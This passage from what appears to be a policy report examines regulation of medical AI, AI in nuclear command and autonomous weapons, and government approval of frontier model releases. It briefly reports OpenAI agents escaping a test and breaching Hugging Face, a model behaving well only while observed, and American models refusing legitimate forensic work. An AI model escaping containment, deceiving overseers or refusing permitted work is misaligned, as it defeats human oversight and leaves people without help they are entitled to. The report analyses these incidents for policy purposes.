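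The FDA falls in between. Its reviewers examine a product before sale, but for most AI devices they compare it with an older product. The comparison is useful if the new device works much like the old one and fails in similar ways. It becomes less useful as developers replace narrow image-reading software with models that can answer a wide range of questions.

### Where general-purpose models don't fit

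All these permits begin with a statement of what the product is for, but a general-purpose model is not limited to a particular use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the difficulties the FDA lists include uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and limited visibility into the models that other companies supply.

The most widely used AI products may not count as medical devices at all. Therapy and companionship topped a 2025 ranking of generative AI uses, but the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, as Steptoe points out. UpDoc had to get clearance for an app that adjusts insulin under a doctor's plan, but a general chatbot can discuss insulin with anyone, and its developer can say it never intended the product as a medical device. OpenAI moved closer to FDA regulation in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT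 Health, which could fall under the agency's authority when professionals use it, according to McCarty (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*.

Updates are another difficulty. A change control plan works when the device company decides when its model changes. If the app runs on a rented model, the model's developer may change it without asking, and the device company may not know what changed. The device company could require a fixed version in its contract, but developers eventually retire old versions.

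The FDA has asked for views on letting a model's developer submit a confidential file about the model, which device companies could then rely on in their own applications. The file would not authorise any medical use, and each company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A similar file could help with the grid agent. The EU's AI Office could hold one on the underlying model, and energy regulators in 27 countries could consult it instead of each asking the developer the same questions. The regulators would still have to test the agent on their own networks.

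### Stopping a system that people have come to rely on

A legal power to stop an AI system is only useful if people can manage without the system. When the DMV suspended Cruise, passengers could take a taxi. A hospital that has relied on AI to read its scans for five years may no longer have enough radiologists to read them all, and a grid operator's engineers may have forgotten how to run the grid manually when demand is high. CISA and its partners warn that staff can lose these manual skills, and the nuclear regulators advise keeping a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI assists.

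An energy regulator will hesitate to order the agent switched off if that might cause a blackout, and the operator will know this. As a condition of the permit, the regulator could require the operator to run one ordinary shift a month and one bad-weather shift every winter without the agent. Those shifts would be somewhat less efficient, but they would show whether the operator could still obey an order to switch the agent off.

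## What limits exist on AI in weapons and nuclear command?

Armed forces approve their own use of AI in weapons, without needing an outside regulator's permission. National law, the laws of war and their governments' promises to one another limit what they can approve. Governments have made the clearest promises about nuclear launch, because nobody could repair the harm and a leader might have only minutes to decide.

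### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The public doesn't know how any country uses AI in nuclear command, but AI could do part of the work wherever computers are already used. The table compares the statement that the United States and China made in 2024 with the broader wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022.

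| Step | What AI might do | US-China statement | US, British and French wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge from radar and satellite data whether an attack has begun | Not mentioned | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision |
| Planning | Suggest targets, flight paths and options | Not mentioned | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision |
| Launch decision | Recommend or order a launch | Covered | Covered |
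| Communication | Check the order and pass it to the crews | Not mentioned | Covered if critical to "executing" the decision |

A promise that covers only the decision leaves a large gap, because the steps leading up to it can still be automated. Lin imagines an automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human still decides, but has only the information the machine supplies. The broader wording narrows this gap but doesn't specify how much a person must do at each step.

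A leader in that position could easily misread an alarm. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a real attack begins on any given day, or about 1 in 270 in a year. An AI warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When it sounds, there is only about a 9% chance that the attack is real, because false alarms are ten times as common as attacks. If a second system with the same error rates also sounds, the chance rises to 99.9%, but only if the two systems fail independently.

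In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working computer in the American warning system, and the tape produced signs of a real attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have been fooled. A second AI reading the same data would probably have made the same mistake.

AI outside the command system can also raise nuclear risk. Lin gives the examples of an AI that finds submarines their owner thought were safe and an AI authorized to attack satellites during a conventional war. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the other side might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Neither wording in the table covers these uses.

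Some uses of AI would probably make nuclear weapons safer. AI could predict which missile parts are about to fail, or alert human reviewers to warning signs about people with access to the weapons.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American summary (The White House, 2024), they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House briefing transcript, 2024).

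The statement has no legal force. It appears in each government's account of a conversation, and it sets up no inspections or complaint procedure. Either country's next leader could abandon it without breaking a treaty. Its value is political, since an official in either country who opposes automating the decision can cite their president's words.

American law goes a little further. The defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" are needed to carry out a president's decision. The policy carries no penalty and doesn't directly address warning systems. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

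The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest text. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS, a Singapore institute, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, so the nuclear-armed states have accepted no new duty.

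Britain, France and the United States voted against a resolution calling for human control over the whole nuclear command system, three years after promising much of it themselves. They may have objected to the wider scope, or to other countries telling them how to run their nuclear forces. A separate resolution on military AI generally passed in committee by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Most of the 44 abstentions on the nuclear resolution therefore probably had more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI.

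### The Pentagon's own permit system

For other weapons, the United States has an internal deployment control, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that steers itself to a building an officer chose.

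A new autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition must agree the second time.

Reviewers must be satisfied that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon, without anyone approving each shot. The reviewers also consider whether the weapon will stay within set limits of time and area, and whether realistic tests support its use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. In that respect the directive is stricter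 than the EU AI Act, which lets a seller plan and assess its own updates.

Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against fast attacks. The speed of such attacks is a good reason to automate the defence, but these systems can still kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

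The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". That need is most likely to arise in a war, when there is least time to test. All of these officials work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and the defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Congress has, however, required notice of any changes and annual reports on approvals until 2029.

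How the directive applies also depends on what counts as part of the weapon. Software that recommends targets to an officer is not itself an autonomous weapon, and a missile fired at a target the officer accepts is semi-autonomous. The software and missile together can therefore avoid senior review even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation.

### Two more years of talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

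The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will states decide whether it should be binding.

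The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Both are fair, because the experts now have a text to write, but no one has committed to obeying it. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

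The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The leading military powers would probably stay out, but a treaty might still discourage their allies and suppliers. The experts' draft would cover more of the important armies if those armies accept it.

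### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Nearly all of these limits rely on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. The main reason to doubt that this will happen is automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a computer's advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. Some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how much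 participants relied on the advice.

The participants were members of the public playing a game, so the results may not carry over to trained officers in combat. The study also compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, rather than training anyone. Still, it suggests that a short introduction to AI could lead officers to trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. Armed forces should test officers after such a course before relying on it.

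In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

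His survey covers civilian government. An army can't review a secret targeting system in public, but it can still collect the evidence, and officials with security clearance from outside the chain of command can examine it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. As of June, the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base but had not officially admitted harming civilians.

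Press reports give the fullest account of what caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline goes further than the officials did. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

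In June, sources told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to choose targets. Shafirko (2026) relayed this in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* for Vesti, a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in American failures. If the account is accurate, officers without any AI could have made the same mistake using the same database. AI might still have contributed by replacing hours of human work during which somebody could have looked at a recent photograph.

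Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

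In March, the Pentagon began investigating a strike that hit a school in Iran and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

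Outsiders therefore don't know what Maven displayed, who approved the target, how long the approver looked at it, or whether the approver could have seen the analyst's note. Without those facts, they can't tell whether the human decision was a real check.

### Time, information and authority

Maven helped American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. Spending one analyst-hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. This is only a rough guide to the workload, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before. But when a military buys faster targeting software and cuts the staff who check for civilians, both changes reduce the time available for each target.

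Time to review an AI system's recommendation is of little use without information from outside that system. An officer approving a strike on a building needs to see the date of the latest image, what is next door, and any record that conflicts with the recommendation. Lin considers AI less risky where people have time to review its output and a clear fact to check it against, such as whether a building is a school. An enemy's intent to attack is much harder to check, so AI is a poor judge of it. In Minab, if the reports are right, information that the building was a school was available for years but never reached the people who needed it.

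The person also needs authority to refuse without damaging their career. Some of Boeing's in-house checkers feared the consequences of raising safety concerns, and a junior officer on the first night of a war probably feels far more pressure. If nobody has reviewed a target in time, the strike should not go ahead.

An army can measure whether its reviewers have enough of all three. It could plant 50 bad targets among several hundred good ones in an exercise. If reviewers catch 45 of them when checking ten targets an hour but only 25 when checking forty, the faster pace lets through five times as many errors. The army could then cap the pace or hire more reviewers. This remedy is limited for nuclear warning because a missile's flight time restricts how long reviewers have.

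### A limit set by the supplier

Anthropic tried to set its own limits in a 2025 Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Amodei refused, arguing that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement almost immediately and said that it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings went in different directions. A federal judge in California temporarily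 blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. (The government's later use of export controls on Anthropic's models was a separate matter.)

The Pentagon has a serious argument, because elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, and a commander can't negotiate with a software company during an operation. But the developer may know better than its customer how the model fails, and companies are normally free to refuse work they consider unsafe. Punishing a refusal also discourages other suppliers from voicing doubts.

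Whoever is right, a supplier's limit is a weak substitute for a public one. It covers only one company's product, and the customer can switch to another supplier. It is also hard to enforce; Amodei, for example, did not know how the military had used Claude. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied in Minab if a human made the final decision there.

### Checking from outside

Satellites have helped governments limit nuclear weapons by detecting missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't detect software. Lin argues that on-site inspectors would do little better, because they would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise what that code was for. He concludes that any agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command would be impossible to verify, and that countries should rely mainly on restraint in their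 own systems.

He is probably right about foreign inspectors. But a country can check its own system much more thoroughly if it lets people outside the chain of command do it. Inspectors or legislators with security clearance could read the logs, watch an exercise and ask which steps would still work with the AI switched off. Their findings might prevent an accident, even though they wouldn't reassure a rival.

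Rivals could also make agreements about things they can see, such as missile silos, which they can count from space. An enemy could destroy missiles in silos in a first strike, which puts pressure on a leader to launch before the warning is certain. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm, though he takes no position on whether to remove them. Removing them could weaken deterrence, but a leader who doesn't have to launch within minutes has time to find out whether the warning system, with or without AI, is wrong.

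## Who should decide when a general-purpose model may be released?

A general-purpose model reaches hospitals, schools, grid operators and criminals on the same day. Rules on its uses come too late for some dangers, because a person who wants help hacking a power company or making a pathogen won't apply for a permit. A rule on release comes in time, but it also delays every harmless use, whereas an army can hold back one weapon without delaying anything else. If one user in a million wanted to attack a power company, a model with 100 million users would have 100 potential attackers. Delaying its release by a month would also keep it from the other 99,999,900 users.

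In most countries, the developer decides when to release a model. The EU's AI Office can make a provider withdraw a model, but providers don't need permission to launch one. The United States worked similarly until 2026, when the government began deciding when some of the most capable models could go on sale, although no law sets out how it should make those decisions.

### How the US government came to approve releases

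In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Because that skill can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them, Anthropic, a private company, decided to release the model only to selected organisations, which was the first release limit of the year.

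On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up the classified testing in which the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure hacking ability, and participation is voluntary. The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he feared it would stifle innovation.

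The order adds that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version it sold to the public. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Five senators describe these events in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). On 26 June, the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

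The government seems to have acted because of a jailbreak, which Amazon had apparently reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Transformer infers that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were readily available.

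OpenAI was next, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 episode showed the government was making a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

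Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### Threshold, decision and appeal

A developer planning a launch would want to know how capable a model must be before the government objects, who makes that decision and how to challenge it, but the capability threshold is secret. The threshold also covers only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a pathogen.

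The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but the order doesn't specify who decides whether it is safe to release, or what happens if the two sides still disagree when the 30 days run out. In June the Commerce Department made the decision, though the order gives it only a consultative role in the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

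The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. US export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency, although a company can still argue that such a decision violates the Constitution. In practice, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating privately for 18 days. The senators asked the administration to explain what notice a company would receive, whether it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and who would hear an appeal.

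The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the result "voluntary" in name only. The evidence is two cases, an order and a request, and no rule requires the next developer to wait. But OpenAI waited for permission it didn't legally need, two weeks after a competitor lost its products overnight. Other developers will probably do the same, which makes the arrangement work much like a licence.

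### China's registration rule

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, this includes chatbots. The company tests its own model and files the results. A 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it isn't supposed to answer.

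This is officially registration, but a company can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes it as a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may say. The institute fears that American vetting could become a similar regime, because officials who control a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

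Unlike an American developer, a Chinese developer can read the test in advance. But many of the questions concern political content, so a high score is weak evidence that a model couldn't attack a power company. The rule also exempts models that a company only develops or uses internally. China's experience suggests that publishing the criteria does not by itself prevent political control, because the criteria can themselves be political. A law would also have to limit the harms that officials may consider.

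### Proposals to license models

In his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a licensing agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger. Most would face light rules, but the riskiest could not be sold until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. This approach suits software that calculates insulin doses, but it works much less well for a general-purpose model because nobody can run a trial of every use that customers will find for it.

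*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues that general-purpose models can develop dangerous abilities without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and that copies can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Developers would assess a model's risks and let outside experts examine it before release, then keep watching for dangers that the tests had missed.

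An agency could license deployment but leave development free. It would have a finished model to test, and researchers could experiment without permission. A 2024 bill that Congress didn't pass came close to this. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to ensure that the most advanced models were evaluated before deployment, somewhat as the government reviews foreign takeovers, according to Sen. Maggie Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

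An agency that approved only releases would have had no authority over the test that led to the hack of Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents that escaped from it were running on an unreleased model. A development licence would cover such a test, but officials would have to grant it before the model existed. They could examine only the company, by asking about matters such as internet access and monitoring. Those questions require no expertise in machine learning, so an agency with few specialists might sensibly start with them.

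### The bills in Congress

None of the main bills requires a developer to get permission before every release. The Senate draft comes closest.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would decide on release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies | The developer, but the government could block an unsafe model | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
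| Secure A.I. Development Act | Access for the NSA 21 days before release | The developer | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A published safety framework and yearly audits | The developer, under its own framework | Introduced in July 2026; one sponsor has outlined changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut a system down | The developer, but the government could order a shutdown later | In a House committee in November 2026 |

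The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further.

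The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, sponsored by Democratic U.S. Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to hand over the whole model, including its weights, but the NSA could respond only with advice. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a licence. A new AI Risk Board, including government appointees and outside experts, some from AI companies, would work out how to test which abilities pose a serious risk. Developers could contest the need to register a model, an option the executive order lacks.

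A developer that withheld its model would have seven days to withdraw it from sale and give the NSA access. After that, it would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. The bill calls this guidance voluntary, yet the developer could still be fined while the NSA was preparing it. Holding every leading model's weights would also make the NSA an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry about the sensitive information the government would collect under the executive order.

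Warner and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, have backed a separate bill for an AI safety board. Schatz told Honolulu Civil Beat that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A "large" developer, defined as one that over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. An assessor licensed by the Commerce Department must judge whether the largest developers'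 precautions are good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model could pass despite a real chance of killing many people. The bill's thresholds are also flawed. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion but sells nothing would not count as large, because it earns less than $50 million. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers are finding ways to get more ability from less training.

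Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay criticizes the fact that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with what happens after a release. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

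The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others. The bill covers a system offered to others only if it earned $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it might escape the law in its first months, when people know least about it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when using it would be justified.

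All these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the kill-switch bill, wants it passed by then. If it isn't, he will be well placed to try again, because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House in January. He and Trahan both want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

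### Does the government know enough to decide?

Many critics doubt that officials could judge a frontier model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the new testing process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The executive order provides no new money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there are not yet methods for measuring loss of control, or certified assessors to apply them. It also warns that Congress might abolish state laws immediately, years before the federal system that should replace them is ready.

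The usual reply is that an agency will acquire expertise only once it has the job and the budget. This is partly true, as AISI built its skills by testing real models. A second reply is that refusing to create a competent licensing body didn't keep officials out of the decision. The government restricted two companies' models in June anyway, and because there was no such body, it did so without an agreed test.

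A licence could also be narrow. Only a few companies make frontier models, and examining ten releases a year for hacking and biological risks would take a team closer in size to AISI than to the FDA. Officials would still lack a reliable test for some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. For those dangers, the agency could honestly report only that it had found no problem.

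### What a delay costs

Every month of review delays useful work, including the repair of software flaws, although customers can keep using the previous model, which limits the harm. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 30-day review would leave the public about 14% behind on that measure, and a 90-day review about 35% behind. This may explain why the industry fought so hard over the 60-day difference.

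An unpredictable delay does more damage than a fixed one. A hospital can plan around a launch that always comes 30 days after the developer submits a model, but not around losing a model it already uses, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The senators warned that businesses might switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice.

The rules should also say what happens if officials miss the deadline. Their silence could count as permission if the model will run only on the developer's own computers, since the government can still order it shut down later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, silence should count as refusal, because no later order could recall the copies people had downloaded.

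### Large firms and political favours

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading firms gain from a system in which they help to write the rules and choose the trusted partners. It notes that OpenAI planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations. The standard answer is to set a high threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would spare start-ups. But a small company can still suffer if its large competitors get early access to the best models as trusted partners and it doesn't.

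Political abuse is now the more serious objection in the United States. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use when its June order switched off the company's models, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was about safety. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly persuaded Trump to delay the executive order until the review period was shorter.

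Supporters of a statute reply that Congress can attach conditions that a president acting alone has no reason to accept. The Center for American Progress suggests mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule a restriction. These conditions would not stop a determined president from pressuring a company in private, but they would give the company a basis for challenging that pressure in court.

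### What an agency may lawfully do

An American agency can require permits only if a statute lets it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system with no plausible basis in law, which helps to explain why the order is voluntary and why the administration turned to export controls when it wanted to impose requirements. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. A ban on publishing weights might raise a further problem, because a court could treat publication as speech, and American courts rarely let the government forbid speech in advance.

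If Congress writes such a law, it shouldn't let one official both set the standard and apply it, as the NSA's director does now. Congress could name the harms that count, such as mass death or the collapse of essential services. A technical body would design and run the tests, and a separate official would decide on release by a fixed date and give written reasons that a court could review. Developers would still decide whether to release models below the threshold, which are nearly all models.

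### Weights that nobody can recall

Licensing works least well for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and a withdrawal order doesn't remove existing copies. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which don't need an American licence to publish at home. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an American release rule can give people time to prepare, but it can't permanently keep criminals from getting the same abilities.

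A release rule would also sacrifice some benefits of open weights. Researchers can study the model directly. A grid operator can run a fixed version on its own computers, so the developer can't change the model after the regulator has approved the agent. During the Hugging Face breach, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

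A developer could keep a new model on its own computers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the record is good. The developer can then still withdraw the model while people are learning the most about it. The delay makes open-source developers wait. It also doesn't stop a competitor abroad from publishing immediately, so the extra months are useful only if someone uses them to repair software or strengthen other defences.

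### Access for vetted users

Defenders can make those repairs if they get the model first. The executive order is meant to allow this, and it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should receive help. But it doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify how long early access lasts, so a model could in theory stay restricted to a few favoured organisations indefinitely.

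The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US standards agency publish criteria for access based on what an organisation does. The criteria might require the grid operator to run essential infrastructure, test only its own systems, have staff who can repair the flaws they find, check every user's identity and keep logs for inspectors. A small utility that met the criteria would have a claim to access even if federal officials had never heard of it, and any utility the government turned down would know which condition it had failed.

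Developers have to vet users before an emergency. In June, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Even vetted partners can lose control of their access. If each of 200 partners has a 1% chance of doing so within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Separate accounts and logs would let the developer find and close a leak, and a shorter period of restricted access would reduce the risk of one.

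A 30-day government review followed by 60 days of access for vetted defenders takes three months. If an open model with similar abilities appears after four to seven months, the public would have the new model for only one to four months before criminals could download an equivalent. The 60 days might still be enough for a utility to find and repair its worst flaws if it has engineers free to do the work. For many small utilities, the shortage of engineers will matter more than access to the model.

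### Checking orders for DNA

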